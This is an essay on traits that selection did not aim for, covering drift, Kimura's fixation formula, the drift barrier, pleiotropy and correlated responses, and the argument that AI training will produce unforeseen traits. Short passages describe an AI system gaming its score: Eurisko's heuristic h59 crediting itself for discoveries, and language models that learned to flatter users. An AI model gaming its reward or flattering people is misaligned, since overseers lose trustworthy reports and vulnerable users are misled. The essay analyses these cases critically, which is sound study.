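# Traits that selection did not aim for: how they arise in evolved and trained systems, and whether they can be predicted

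## The argument from evolved minds, and the kinds of unselected trait

An unselected trait is a feature that an organism has for some reason other than natural selection favouring it. The whiteness of bone is a standard example. Bone is white because it contains a lot of calcium, and nobody supposes that ancestral animals with whiter skeletons left more young. Biologists have argued for decades about how common such traits are, most famously since *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) criticised the habit of breaking an organism into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each.

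Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up the question. Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly changing it in whatever direction scores better, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Some writers infer that minds made this way will pick up unselected traits much as evolved minds did, including traits that nobody wants or expects.

### How selection and training work

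Darwin's theory has three ingredients: variation, inheritance and selection. Members of a species differ, and offspring inherit some of those differences but not others, such as a wing deformed in an accident. Some heritable differences lead their bearers to leave more offspring. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998), a guide to evolutionary concepts for psychologists, gives the example of finches living among nut-bearing trees. Birds whose beaks crack nuts more easily tend to live long enough to breed, their chicks inherit the beak, and over many generations it becomes the usual one.

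Fitness here means success in passing on genes, not health or strength. An animal can increase its fitness without having young of its own, for example by helping a sister raise hers, because the sister carries many of the same genes.

An organism's genotype is the set of gene variants it carries. Its phenotype is the set of traits that those genes and its surroundings produce, such as its beak, bones and behaviour. Selection acts on the phenotype, since a bird cracks nuts with its beak, but parents pass on the genotype. One gene can affect several parts of the phenotype, so a variant that spreads because of its effect on one part brings its other effects with it.

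Engineers have copied natural selection in a method called evolutionary search. A program generates many candidate solutions to a problem, such as circuits, programs or pictures, and scores them. It then discards the low scorers, makes altered copies of the rest, and repeats. The engineer's scoring rule takes the place of fitness. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) discusses work from 2015 in which Nguyen and colleagues used evolutionary search to find images that a neural network confidently misidentified.

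Most current AI systems come from a different procedure, called gradient descent. A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which determine its output for a given input. Gradient descent measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce that error, makes all the changes at once, and repeats. Unlike evolution, it works on one network instead of a population, and it calculates changes instead of relying on random mutations.

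Developers of large language models first use gradient descent to train a network to predict text. They then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer or takes an action, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The gap between genotype and phenotype has a rough counterpart here, because the reward depends on behaviour but training changes the parameters, each of which may affect many behaviours.

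### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument from evolved minds goes like this:

1. Evolved minds carry traits that natural selection did not favour.
2. Those traits come from general features of selection, not from peculiarities of life on Earth.
3. Engineers who build AI systems by selection or training use a process with the same features.
4. So their systems will carry unwanted traits that nobody can foresee.

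Few people state the argument this bluntly. The best-known popular argument like it is in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. Its main example is the squirrel, whose bare urge to hoard nuts was far easier for mutation and selection to produce than a plan to store them. A squirrel could in theory store nuts because it wants descendants and understands winter, but that takes a sophisticated brain, and the ancestors of squirrels had to get through the winter without one. On this account, gradient descent likewise settles on whatever mechanism most easily produces better-scoring behaviour, "even if that winds up building unintended drives into the machine".

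The claim about foresight is older. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined someone copying an AI many times, mutating the copies blindly and keeping those that play the best chess. Any feature that chess does not test would tend to disappear. With enough computing power the result might be a superintelligence, and about its character he wrote only "I don't know what it would be." But in the same passage he expected the AI to acquire an instinct for protecting its pawns and none for protecting its own memory system, because pawns come under threat during play, while the only threat to the AI's code and state is losing a game. So even in this thought experiment, someone who knows the scoring rule can foresee quite a lot about the result.

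The four steps need different evidence. Step 2 depends on population genetics and anatomy, which are covered first below. They explain how chance spreads a gene variant, how selection on one trait changes another, and which traits result from body structure and ancestry. Step 1 concerns minds in particular. The human cases come next and are much less settled than the anatomical ones.

Programs, circuits and robots produced by evolutionary search test step 3 most directly. For neural networks, that step depends on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection, which is disputed. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* argues that under a few assumptions evolution becomes gradient descent in the limit, while *The Selfish Machine* argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. Step 4 needs measurements on trained systems,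 such as the calculation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) of how a trait's level changes with the reward in a small model. Step 4 also needs a record of whether anyone has predicted such changes in advance.

Step 4 would not follow even if the first three were true. They would show only that AI systems will have unselected traits, not that these traits will be unwanted or that nobody can foresee them. The whiteness of bone, for example, is an unselected trait that does no harm, and anyone who knew that selection would make skeletons from calcium compounds could have predicted it. How much the argument supports therefore depends on which kinds of unselected trait there are.

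### Adaptations, by-products, noise, leftovers and mismatch

Buss and colleagues sort the products of evolution into adaptations, by-products and a "residue of noise". They define an adaptation as a characteristic that organisms inherit and reliably develop, and that became a feature of the species through natural selection because it helped reproduction, directly or indirectly, while it was evolving. Whether a trait is an adaptation therefore depends on its past effects on reproduction, not on whether it is useful today. The evidence for an adaptation is special design. The more complex, economical and precise a trait's fit to some problem is, the less likely it is that the trait arose by chance or as a by-product of something else.

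The skeleton has examples of all three classes, and of two more that matter for the argument. The strength of bone is presumably an adaptation. Its whiteness is a by-product, because the calcium that makes bone strong also makes it white. Calling a trait a by-product is also a substantive hypothesis, and Buss and colleagues hold it to the same standard as a claim of adaptation. Whoever proposes it should generally name the adaptation and explain how the by-product is tied to it. That takes far more explanation for a human capacity such as music than for the whiteness of bone.

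Small ridges and asymmetries that vary between people's skeletons are noise if they come from gene variants that neither help nor hurt. (A kink left by a childhood fracture is not heritable, so it is not a product of evolution.) Unlike a by-product, noise has no tie to anything functional. The colour of bone is a by-product because it comes with the calcium that makes bone strong, whereas a skeleton could lose a harmless ridge and keep its strength. Buss and colleagues use the example of a reading lamp, whose function is to give light. The bulb's heat is a by-product of producing light, and small bumps in its glass are noise.

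A leftover is a trait that has wholly or partly lost the function it had in ancestors. The human tailbone is what remains of an ancestral tail, though some muscles still attach to it. Leftovers count as unselected because past selection for tails does not explain why the remnant is still here. Leftovers tend not to last. Buss and colleagues imagine a flying bird whose descendants stop flying. The feathers lose their role in flight but persist for a while. A trait that selection no longer maintains at all decays as mutations accumulate and other parts of the body compete for the energy it uses.

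Mismatch is different again, because the trait is an adaptation but the surroundings have changed. Bone thickens under load and thins without it, which presumably saves material in an active animal. In an astronaut or a bedridden patient, the same response weakens the skeleton. Buss and colleagues' examples include hedgehogs rolling into a ball in front of cars and the human taste for fatty food.

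An imaginary machine in Yudkowsky's 2001 text helps to distinguish mismatch from a failure that looks very similar. The machine crawls about meeting numbers, and its lineage does well when it raises a number to 67. It has evolved one reflex at a time: add 5 to 62, add 4 to 63, add 3 to 64. It has no reflex for 61 yet, so it may well add 8 when it meets that number. This error is closer to noise, because selection has not yet shaped the machine's response to 61. If the total that benefits the lineage then changes to 68, every existing reflex becomes wrong, which is mismatch, and mutation and selection will have to correct the reflexes one by one. Both failures surprise an observer who thinks of the machine as aiming at 67, but not one who thinks of it as a bundle of reflexes. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whom Yudkowsky quotes, describe organisms as "adaptation-executers"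 for this reason.

Once the classes are separated, the squirrel is an odd example to use for step 1, because hoarding nuts is an adaptation. The taste for sugar, the other main biological example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also an adaptation, though modern food has turned it into a mismatch. Neither is an unselected trait, but both support a related claim, that selection favours rough proxies for fitness and that these stop matching fitness when conditions change. That may be a good reason to worry about AI, but it can be true whether or not evolved minds contain by-products, so evidence for one claim should not automatically count as evidence for the other.

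### Two senses of "random"

Saying that a trait "arose from random variation" does not distinguish it from an adaptation, though people sometimes use the phrase that way. Every adaptation begins with a mutation in a single individual. Most mutations damage the existing design, but the occasional helpful one spreads over successive generations. Building a human eye takes thousands of genes, and the useful variants among them all began by accident. *"Just not so stories": Exaptations, spandrels, and constraints* (2002), a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, describes mutations as arising "by purest accident", with selection then acting on whatever effects they happen to have. Random, in this first sense, means only that mutations occur without regard to what the organism needs.

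The second sense of "random" concerns why a trait spreads. Suppose a storm kills most of the finches on an island regardless of their beaks, and the few survivors happen to have pale feet, which are now common there. The mutations behind the pale feet and the nut-cracking beak were equally accidental, but the beak spread because of what it did, while the pale feet spread by luck. A trait is random in a way that distinguishes it from an adaptation only if it spread by this kind of luck. The white color of bone is not random in this sense either, because it spread along with calcium and would presumably do so again.

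Variation arises by chance, but this limits prediction less than it might seem to. Someone who knows that a bird population mainly eats nuts can expect stronger beaks without knowing which mutation will produce them. The expectation can fail if no suitable mutation exists, which is presumably why every attempt to breed dairy cattle that bear mostly female calves has failed. By-products are about as predictable as the adaptations they accompany, provided that the link between them is known. In practice it often isn't, but research can uncover more of these links. The main obstacle, at least to predicting a particular trait, is chance in which traits spread.

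### Two senses of "unwanted"

A trait can be bad by the selection criterion, meaning that it lowers fitness or reward, or bad by the designer's intention. Natural selection has no designer, so only the first standard applies to it, and a harmful trait can still spread if it comes with a large enough benefit. Buss and colleagues suggest testosterone as an example. Its rise at puberty brings growth and sexual maturity but also weakens the immune system, and they presume it evolved because the gains outweighed the illness over many generations. Human well-being is a third standard. Psychologists often call a habit "maladaptive" when they mean that it makes people unhappy, whether or not it lowers fitness. People can also value traits that selection did not aim for. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that love and friendship are no less precious for being accidents of a process that selected for gene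 propagation.

In engineering, both standards apply, and they can give different answers, because the designer trains the system on a scoring rule that only stands for what the designer wants. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of language models that flatter their users. It attributes the habit to training that often rewarded flattery, and notes that the habit becomes dangerous when a user is close to psychosis. The designers did not want flattery, but it counts as wanted under the scoring rule because it earned reward.

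Objective gaming means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. An early case comes from Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented its own rules of thumb and gave each a numerical worth. One of the first, h59, rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat's group could not at first see what it was doing, then found that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, h59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. According to Lenat, as quoted by Yudkowsky, they fixed this by putting a small part of the code where the rules could not modify it.

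The rise of h59 surprised its makers and was useless to them, but the scoring rule favoured exactly what h59 did. Objective gaming is therefore not an unselected trait, and this affects what a developer should do about it. The developer can correct gaming by repairing the score. When a bad trait is a by-product of a good one, the score may already be right, and the developer has to find and loosen whatever links the two traits. When the trait comes from a mismatch between training and use, the developer can leave the score and the link alone, and should make the training conditions closer to those of use.

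These cases can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A model may flatter because raters rewarded flattery, or because they rewarded a warm tone and flattery came with it. To tell which, researchers would need to check which answers raters rewarded, and preferably run an experiment that rewards warm answers only when they don't flatter.

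## How chance fixes traits that selection did not favour

Genetic drift is a change in how common a gene variant is due to chance. It happens in every generation, and the storm that left an island with mostly pale-footed finches was an extreme case. Some animals die in accidents or never find a mate, for reasons unrelated to their genes. Those that breed give each offspring only one of their two copies of each gene, at random. So even a variant with no effect on the body becomes slightly more or less common from one generation to the next.

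### How drift works

In a population of ten finches, each bird has two copies of a gene, making 20 in all. Suppose 10 of these copies are a variant for pale feet that neither helps nor harms the birds. If the next generation also has ten birds, its 20 copies are roughly a random draw from the parents' copies. Ten pale copies is the most likely result, but 8 or 12 would not be unusual. If there are 12, the next draw comes from a pool that is 60% pale, and nothing pulls the share back towards half. The share keeps changing at random until it reaches zero or 100%. At 100% the variant is fixed, and only a new mutation or an immigrant can bring the alternative back.

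Drift is weaker in large populations for the same reason that a large poll is more accurate than a small one. A variant at 50% frequency typically moves by about 11 percentage points in a generation among ten finches, but by less than 0.04 points among a million.

A new mutation starts as one copy among 2N, where N is the number of individuals. If it is neutral, its chance of eventual fixation is 1/(2N). This is because all copies of the gene will eventually descend from a single copy that exists today, and when no copy has an advantage, each of the 2N is equally likely to be that ancestor. In a population of 10,000, a new neutral mutation therefore has a 1 in 20,000 chance of fixation and almost always disappears.

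Larger populations make up for this by producing more mutations. If each copy mutates at a rate μ per generation, 2Nμ new mutations appear each generation, and a fraction 1/(2N) of them become fixed. The factors of 2N cancel, so neutral changes accumulate at the rate μ regardless of population size.

Real populations fluctuate in size, and some members breed far more than others, so drift is stronger than a head count would suggest. Geneticists therefore use the effective population size, Ne. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) defines Ne as the size of a model population that would experience as much drift as the real one. Ne is typically far below the number of breeding individuals. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) gives a range from about 100,000 in multicellular organisms to about a billion in bacteria.

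### Kimura's formula

Most mutations that affect the body are not exactly neutral. The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the probability u that a new mutation will reach fixation when selection and drift act together:

u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Here s is the change in fitness that one copy causes, and two copies cause twice the change. If s is −0.001, carriers of one copy leave on average 0.1% fewer offspring than non-carriers. N is the size of an idealised population whose effective size equals its head count. When s is close to zero, the top of the fraction is about 2s and the bottom is about 4Ns, so the fraction is close to the neutral value of 1/(2N). *The dynamics of alternative pathways to compensatory substitution* uses the same formula for harmful mutations, but with the signs reversed because it defines s as the reduction in fitness.

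With N = 10,000, the neutral probability is 0.00005. For s = −0.00001 the formula gives about 0.000041, so this slightly harmful variant fixes about 81% as often as a neutral one. For s = −0.0001 the figure drops to about 7%. For s = −0.001 it is less than one part in a million billion, which for practical purposes is never. The same calculation for other population sizes gives the following chances of fixation, as a share of the neutral chance:

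| Cost of one copy | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 98% | 81% | 7% |
| 0.0001 | 81% | 7% | practically never |
| 0.001 | 7% | practically never | practically never |

The percentages repeat along the diagonals because, for small s, the result depends almost entirely on the product Ns. Chance can fix a harmful variant only if each copy lowers fitness by much less than 1/N, or at most by about 1/N. Drift should therefore leave a species with many slight defects and hardly any large ones, but the slight ones can add up. After fixation every individual carries two copies of each defect, so ten thousand defects that each lower fitness by 0.00001 per copy would together lower it by roughly a fifth compared with an organism that had none, if their effects simply add.

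Chance also eliminates beneficial mutations. With N = 10,000, a variant that raises fitness by 1% is about 400 times as likely to fix as a neutral one, but its chance is still only about 2%. Otherwise it disappears, usually while it is still rare.

Someone who knows the population size and how harmful mutations typically are can estimate how many slight defects will accumulate, but not which ones. Another population under identical selection would end up with a different set, much as two training runs of the same neural network can end with different quirks.

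Larger defects can sometimes fix too. If a population falls to 50 and stays there, a variant that reduces fitness by 1% fixes about 31% as often as a neutral one. A harmful variant can also spread because it sits next to a useful one on the chromosome, as the next section discusses. *From Bad to Good* points out that Kimura's formula assumes the mutant lineage does not change again before it spreads or dies out. *The dynamics of alternative pathways to compensatory substitution* models a case where it does, in which two mutations are each harmful alone but harmless together. A lineage with the first can therefore recover by acquiring the second.

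### The drift barrier

The formula also implies a limit on how far selection can improve a trait. Suppose each improvement to an enzyme adds less fitness than the last. Eventually the next gain is so small that drift outweighs selection. In a talk on the evolution of multicellular life, Lynch (2012) put that point at an advantage of 1/(2Ne) and called it the drift barrier.

The barrier is gradual, because selection weakens as the effects of mutations get smaller. By Kimura's formula, a mutation that improves fitness by s is e^(4Ns) times as likely to fix as one that reduces it by s. At s = 1/(2N), that ratio is about 7. If damaging mutations were also about 7 times as common as improving ones, the two kinds would fix equally often, and the enzyme would on average stop getting better. If damaging mutations were even more common, it would stop further from the best possible design. Selection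 can therefore act on an enzyme indefinitely without perfecting it.

Lynch's main example is the mutation rate. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so an organism would seem to do best with none. A variant that makes DNA copying slightly less accurate causes extra mutations, but in a sexual species recombination soon separates the variant from them. According to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, selection against the variant is therefore about equal to the harm from the extra mutations it causes in one generation. In a small population, that harm can be too slight for selection to remove the variant, so small populations should have higher mutation rates.

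Over large evolutionary distances, mutation rates fall as effective population size rises, as the drift-barrier hypothesis predicts. De Manuel and colleagues report that rates per generation differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between single-celled organisms with huge effective populations and vertebrates with small ones. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) reports that the rate also falls as the amount of coding DNA rises, presumably because inaccurate copying does more harm in a genome with more coding DNA. Within mammals, the fit to the hypothesis is doubtful. Across animals, the rates all lie within about a factor of ten of one another, and de Manuel and colleagues think fairly strong selection must be keeping them in that range.

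*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* raises a more serious objection. It calculates where the drift barrier should lie for several species. The actual mutation rate is over 3,000 times higher than the calculated barrier in baker's yeast and more than 100 times higher in fruit flies. The calculations depend on the parameters assumed, but gaps this large suggest that something other than drift is keeping mutation rates up. One possibility is that more accurate copying takes too much time or energy.

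That is a problem for Lynch's explanation of mutation rates, but it doesn't affect Kimura's arithmetic, and there is other evidence that selection is less effective in smaller populations. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, a review of the debate about drift, notes that DNA sequences which switch genes on and off have stayed much the same in rodents but decay quickly in primates, whose effective populations are smaller. Studies of gene expression and of how cells edit the messages copied from genes also tend to fit this pattern, but genome size mostly does not. Lynch argued that weak selection produces large, cluttered genomes, but Galtier finds that effective population size predicts genome size in only some comparisons.

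Selection is relatively imprecise in humans because their effective population size, Ne, is small. When mutation and drift balance, the share of neutral DNA sites at which a person's two copies differ is about 4Neμ, where μ is now the mutation rate per site. In humans that share is about 1 in 1,000 and μ is about 1.2 in 100 million, so Ne is about 20,000, though geneticists often use a round 10,000. Ne is far below today's population of billions because the growth is recent, and the estimate reflects hundreds of thousands of years in which there were far fewer people.

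At an Ne of 10,000, the barrier is at a fitness loss of 0.00005, which means that 20,000 carriers leave about as many children as 19,999 non-carriers. A variant this harmful still fixes about 31% as often as a neutral one. In fruit flies, with an Ne of around a million, it would practically never fix. The human body and brain very likely contain a good number of defects this small. But drift does not explain a human trait that is elaborate or greatly reduces fitness, unless the trait reduced fitness much less when it spread than it does now.

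### Harmful variants that never reach fixation

A species can also carry harmful variants that selection is removing, because mutation keeps supplying new ones. Geneticists call the resulting equilibrium mutation–selection balance.

In the usual formula, s is the fraction by which two copies of the variant reduce a person's fitness, and h is the share of that reduction that a person with only one copy has. While the variant is rare, nearly all its carriers have one copy, so selection removes a fraction of about hs of the copies in each generation. If the variant's frequency is q, selection lowers it by about hsq per generation, while mutation adds new copies at the rate μ. The two are equal when q is about μ/(hs).

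Suppose that one gene copy in 100,000 mutates to a harmful form each generation, that two harmful copies lower fitness by 2%, and that one copy lowers it by half as much (h = 0.5). Then hs is 0.01, and the harmful form's expected frequency, q, is 0.00001/0.01, or one in 1,000. About one person in 500 carries it. Chance will practically never fix it in a population of 10,000, because selection against a 1% loss of fitness is far too strong. But if 1,000 genes were like this one, the average person would carry two such variants, and most people would carry at least one.

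Data from living people fit this general picture, with drift added. Researchers have compared the DNA of many people to find variants associated with height, body weight, disease and other traits. Koch and Sunyaev (2021), in *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation*, review the results and find that variants with larger effects tend to be rarer. Researchers usually measure this by modelling the average squared effect of a variant at frequency x as proportional to (x(1 − x))^α. If selection did not act on the variants, α would be zero. For the traits studied, it consistently falls between −0.5 and −0.2, so variants at 1% frequency have an average squared effect about two to five times that of variants at 50%. The likely reason is that selection keeps large-effect variants rare. This is relevant to whether mental disorders persist as harmful variation, which the section on the human mind discusses.

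Koch and Sunyaev point out that selection may act on the variants that affect a trait because those variants are harmful in some other way. Their example is an arbitrary bone, whose exact size might not matter at all but depends on the same genes as overall body size.

### Relaxed selection and the vitamin C gene

How harmful a variant is depends on circumstances, so a defect that selection once removed may later be harmless. When a trait matters less than it used to, biologists say that selection on it is relaxed. Mutations that damage the trait are then closer to neutral, so their chance of fixing under Kimura's formula rises, and some of them fix.

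The standard human example is the inability to make vitamin C. Most vertebrates make it from glucose, using an enzyme encoded by the gene GULO for the last step. The human copy of this gene does not work. According to *The Genetics of Vitamin C Loss in Vertebrates*, GULO in monkeys, apes and humans has lost seven of the twelve coding segments found in working versions. *Vitamin C*, a later review, dates the gene's failure to about 61 million years ago and includes tarsiers among the primates without a working copy, while lemurs and lorises still have one. People who get too little vitamin C from food develop scurvy, which can kill them.

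The neutral explanation is that these ancestors ate so much fruit and foliage that making vitamin C gave them no advantage. The timing is consistent with this. Neutral mutations become fixed at the rate at which they occur, so if disabling mutations occurred at a rate of one in a million per generation, one would become fixed after about a million generations on average, which is a few million years for a small primate.

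The adaptive explanation is that losing the gene helped. Making vitamin C uses up glucose, and the enzyme's reaction releases hydrogen peroxide, which can damage cells. An animal with plenty of vitamin C in its diet might do slightly better without making its own. By Kimura's formula, even a fitness gain of 0.0001 would make fixation about four times as likely as for a neutral loss in a population of 10,000.

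Losses in other animals do not show whether chance or selection spread the mutation that first disabled the gene. Guinea pigs lost the gene independently about 14 million years ago, and *Recent Loss of Vitamin C Biosynthesis Ability in Bats* lists further losses among bats, songbirds and fish. One would expect repeated losses if the gene becomes dispensable whenever the diet supplies enough vitamin C, but also if losing it is useful under the same conditions. The gene's present state does not help either, because further damage did no harm once the gene had stopped working, so it would have decayed in the same way in either case.

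Whichever account is right, the loss cannot have done much harm when it spread. It became a serious problem much later, for example on long sea voyages without fresh food. So the limit on what drift can fix applies only to the conditions in which a variant spreads, and the variant may still be harmful in new ones. Even so, a biologist who knew which animals got plenty of vitamin C from their food could have predicted that GULO was at risk of being lost in them, though not which mutation would disable it or when.

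### Neutral theory and the selectionist reply

In the 1950s and 1960s, most evolutionary biologists attributed almost all evolutionary change to selection. Kimura proposed in 1968 that most change in DNA and proteins is instead due to drift. In his neutral theory, many mutations are harmful, but selection removes those before they spread, and most of the mutations that do spread are neutral. His colleague Tomoko Ohta extended the theory in 1973 to nearly neutral mutations, such as the slightly harmful ones in the table above.

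Kimura's first argument was a calculation that proteins were changing too fast for selection to be responsible. When selection replaces one variant with another, individuals without the new variant leave fewer young, and a population can sustain only so much of this at once. He later put more weight on the apparently steady rate at which proteins change, since neutral mutations, unlike adaptations, should fix at a steady rate.

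Both arguments have since weakened. In *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*, Kern and Hahn point out that Kimura overestimated the number of protein-coding sites by a factor of about 100, and that proteins change less steadily than he thought. Their main evidence against the theory comes from a test that compares DNA changes that alter a protein with silent ones, which leave it the same because different DNA sequences can code for the same building block. If neither kind is adaptive, the ratio between them should be the same for variants within a species and for fixed differences between species. An excess of protein-altering differences between species suggests that selection spread them. By this test, selection fixed about half of all protein changes in fruit flies.

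In humans, the same test gives an overall estimate of around zero, though Kern and Hahn note that proteins that interact with pathogens show plenty of adaptation. Galtier reports that estimates across all the species studied range from nearly zero to about 90%, partly because researchers used different genes and methods.

Jensen, Payseur and colleagues (2019), in *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on*, reply that the fruit-fly figure mostly concerns protein-coding DNA, which makes up less than 2% of the human genome. Kern and Hahn's argument from linkage is that selection on nearby genes disturbs variation almost everywhere in the genome. Jensen and colleagues reply that this does not change a neutral mutation's chance of fixation, and that it lowers the effective population size of the affected stretch, which makes drift more important there.

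Part of the disagreement is about what the term "neutral theory" should cover. Kern and Hahn take the theory to claim that differences between species are neutral. They reject that claim, but they don't dispute that neutral mutations exist or that large parts of many genomes have no function. Jensen and colleagues defend a looser version in which drift and the removal of harmful mutations are the baseline, with occasional adaptations in addition. Galtier seems about right in concluding that the protein data refute the claim that most observable changes are neutral, but also show beyond dispute that drift matters.

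*Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (2025) challenges the view that most fixed mutations are neutral. It estimates from laboratory measurements that about 1% of protein-altering mutations are beneficial. By Kimura's formula, if 1% of mutations gave a 1% advantage in a population of 10,000, they would account for at least four-fifths of all fixed changes. In laboratory evolution under constant conditions, protein-altering changes typically accumulate faster than silent ones, as expected if many of them help, but comparisons of natural genomes almost always show the reverse. The proposed explanation, which Chen and Zhang had put forward in 2020, is that conditions in nature keep changing. A mutation starts to spread because it helps, then becomes harmful before it can fix, so the long-term record looks neutral.

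The referees, whose reports are public, liked the idea better than the estimated share of beneficial mutations. One noted that leaving out essential genes would inflate that share, and that a slightly stricter threshold could bring it back to what neutral theory allows. Another objected that fitness measured in very artificial environments may be a poor guide to fitness in the wild. Even if the estimate is too high, an evolutionary record that looks neutral does not prove that selection was absent.

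### Why neutral DNA does not mean neutral traits

Even if most DNA changes are neutral, most traits may not be. Suppose that two species differ at a million DNA sites, and that 990,000 of the differences have no effect on the body or behaviour. The other 10,000 would account for every difference an observer could see. Selection could have spread all of those 10,000, and neutral theory would still be right about 99% of the DNA differences. Although it is sympathetic to neutral theory, *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* says that how far neutral evolution shapes visible traits is still poorly understood.

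Lynch's 2018 model estimates how far drift can move a visible trait away from the optimum that selection favours. In the model, a population's average value for the trait varies around the optimum, over very long periods or across many populations, with a variance of about (ω² + σ²)/(2Ne). Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait among individuals, ω measures how gently fitness falls off away from the optimum, and Ne is the effective population size. Lynch argues that species can therefore differ in a trait even when selection on it is identical in all of them.

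The size of those differences depends on how strongly selection acts. Human height, for example, has a σ of around 7 centimetres. If people two standard deviations from the optimum leave about 8% fewer children, ω is about five times σ, and with an Ne of 10,000, drift would typically move average height by about a quarter of a centimetre. (Lynch wrote the formula for organisms with one copy of each gene, so only the rough size carries over.) Drift alone therefore has little effect on a trait under even this much selection, though biased mutation could push the average further, and much weaker selection would let it drift much more.

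A claim that some human behaviour spread by chance therefore needs evidence that the behaviour reduced reproductive success very little when it spread. Such evidence is hard to get. In a population of 10,000, a reduction of 0.01% is enough to stop most variants that would otherwise fix by chance. Family sizes vary so much that a researcher would have to count the children of several hundred million carriers and as many non-carriers to detect a difference that small.

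## How selection for one trait changes others

Selection for one trait can change another that it does not favour if the two are genetically correlated, meaning that animals with genes for a high value of one also tend to carry genes for a high (or low) value of the other. The change in the second trait is called the correlated response. A biologist with the right measurements can predict the direction and rough size of a correlated response, unlike a change caused by drift, which is random.

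### Pleiotropy and linkage

One source of genetic correlation is pleiotropy, in which a single gene affects several traits. The gene's product may act in several parts of the body, or in an early chemical step that several later processes depend on.

The other source is linkage. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to pass to offspring together, so a variant can spread because its neighbour is useful, which is called hitchhiking. If the mutation for a stronger beak arose in a finch that happened to carry a variant for pale feet at a neighbouring gene, pale feet would spread along with strong beaks.

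A correlation between traits due to chance linkage fades over generations, and in another population it may run in the opposite direction. It fades because matching chromosomes swap segments when an animal makes eggs or sperm, and this recombination sometimes separates neighbouring variants. If recombination separates two genes in 1% of eggs and sperm, the association between their variants halves about every 69 generations. For genes on different chromosomes, it halves every generation. Recombination can't separate the two effects of one pleiotropic variant, so a correlation due to pleiotropy should last, and should recur in other populations with the same variants.

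Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects both traits, can keep traits more strongly correlated than linkage between separate genes, even when the linked genes are always inherited together. Chebib and Guillaume (2021), in *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, simulated populations of 5,000 animals for 50,000 generations while selection favoured certain combinations of two traits. In some populations, 120 genes each affected both traits. In others, there were 120 pairs of neighbouring genes, with one gene in each pair affecting each trait. The genetic correlation between the traits was lower with the pairs, even when recombination never separated them, and the difference was larger when mutations were rarer. A single mutation in a pleiotropic gene can change both traits, whereas a linked pair needs two mutations.

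In real data, pleiotropy and linkage are hard to tell apart. Chebib and Guillaume mention a study of 1,094 traits that counted 44% of genes as pleiotropic. It assigned each DNA variant to the closest gene, so some of those genes may only be neighbours of the one responsible. The difference matters in medicine. Some variants associated with a higher risk of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, are also associated with a lower risk of rheumatoid arthritis. A therapy that repairs a single variant with both effects would lower the risk of one disease but raise the risk of the other. If two linked variants are responsible, the therapy could repair one and leave the other alone.

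Selection can also build a correlation between traits by favouring particular combinations of variants. Dudycha, Snoke-Smith and Alía (2012), in *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*, looked for this in water fleas from four lakes in Michigan. Water fleas can clone themselves, but those in two of the lakes reproduce sexually much more often than the others. The researchers took roughly the ten largest and ten smallest clones from each lake and compared their growth and reproduction. Pleiotropy should produce the same correlated responses however common sex is, while chance linkage should produce weaker ones where sex, and so recombination, is common. Instead, reproductive output and adult growth responded more strongly where sex is common. Dudycha and colleagues infer that selection had favoured these combinations of variants and that sex had helped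 to produce them. With only four lakes, though, some other difference between the lakes could be the cause.

### The size of a correlated response

The standard formula for the correlated response in one generation is:

CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_g · σ_Y

X is the trait under selection and Y is the other trait. The selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average for X, in standard deviations. A breeder who keeps the top 38% of a population has an i of about 1. A trait's heritability, h², is the share of its variation that comes from gene effects that parents reliably pass on. h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y. The genetic correlation between X and Y, r_g, runs from −1 to 1, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y.

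Suppose that X is body weight in mice and Y is fatness, with i = 1, both heritabilities at 0.4 and r_g = 0.5. The chosen parents are one standard deviation heavier than average. Their offspring inherit 0.4 of that difference, so average weight rises by 0.4 standard deviations. The square root of 0.4 is about 0.632, so average fatness rises by 1 × 0.632 × 0.632 × 0.5, or 0.2 standard deviations. After ten generations at this rate, the mice would be 4 standard deviations heavier and 2 standard deviations fatter, even if the breeder selected only for weight.

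The genetic correlation, r_g, can differ a lot from the observed correlation. Some mice are both heavy and fat because they got more food, and their young don't inherit the effect. Breeders therefore estimate r_g from relatives, for example by mating each male with several females and checking whether heavy males tend to have fat offspring.

For any number of traits, the same calculation takes the form:

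Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average, and β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly. G is a table, or matrix, with each trait's genetic variance on the diagonal and the genetic covariance of each pair of traits in the other cells. For the mice, measured in standard deviations, both variances are 0.4 and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the breeder selects only on weight, β is (1, 0), and the result is the same as before:

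- weight: 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4
- fatness: 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2

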